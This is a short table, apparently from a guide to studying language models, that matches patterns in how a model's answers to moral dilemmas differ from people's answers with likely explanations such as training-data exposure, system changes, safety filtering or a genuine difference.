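| The difference appears only in the published stories | The model met those stories in training |
| The difference appears only in one session | The developer changed the system |
| The difference disappears when researchers exclude refusals | Safety training or a safety filter |
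| The difference appears in all forms of the question, both sets of stories and both sessions, with or without refusals | A real difference in how the model and people answer such dilemmas |
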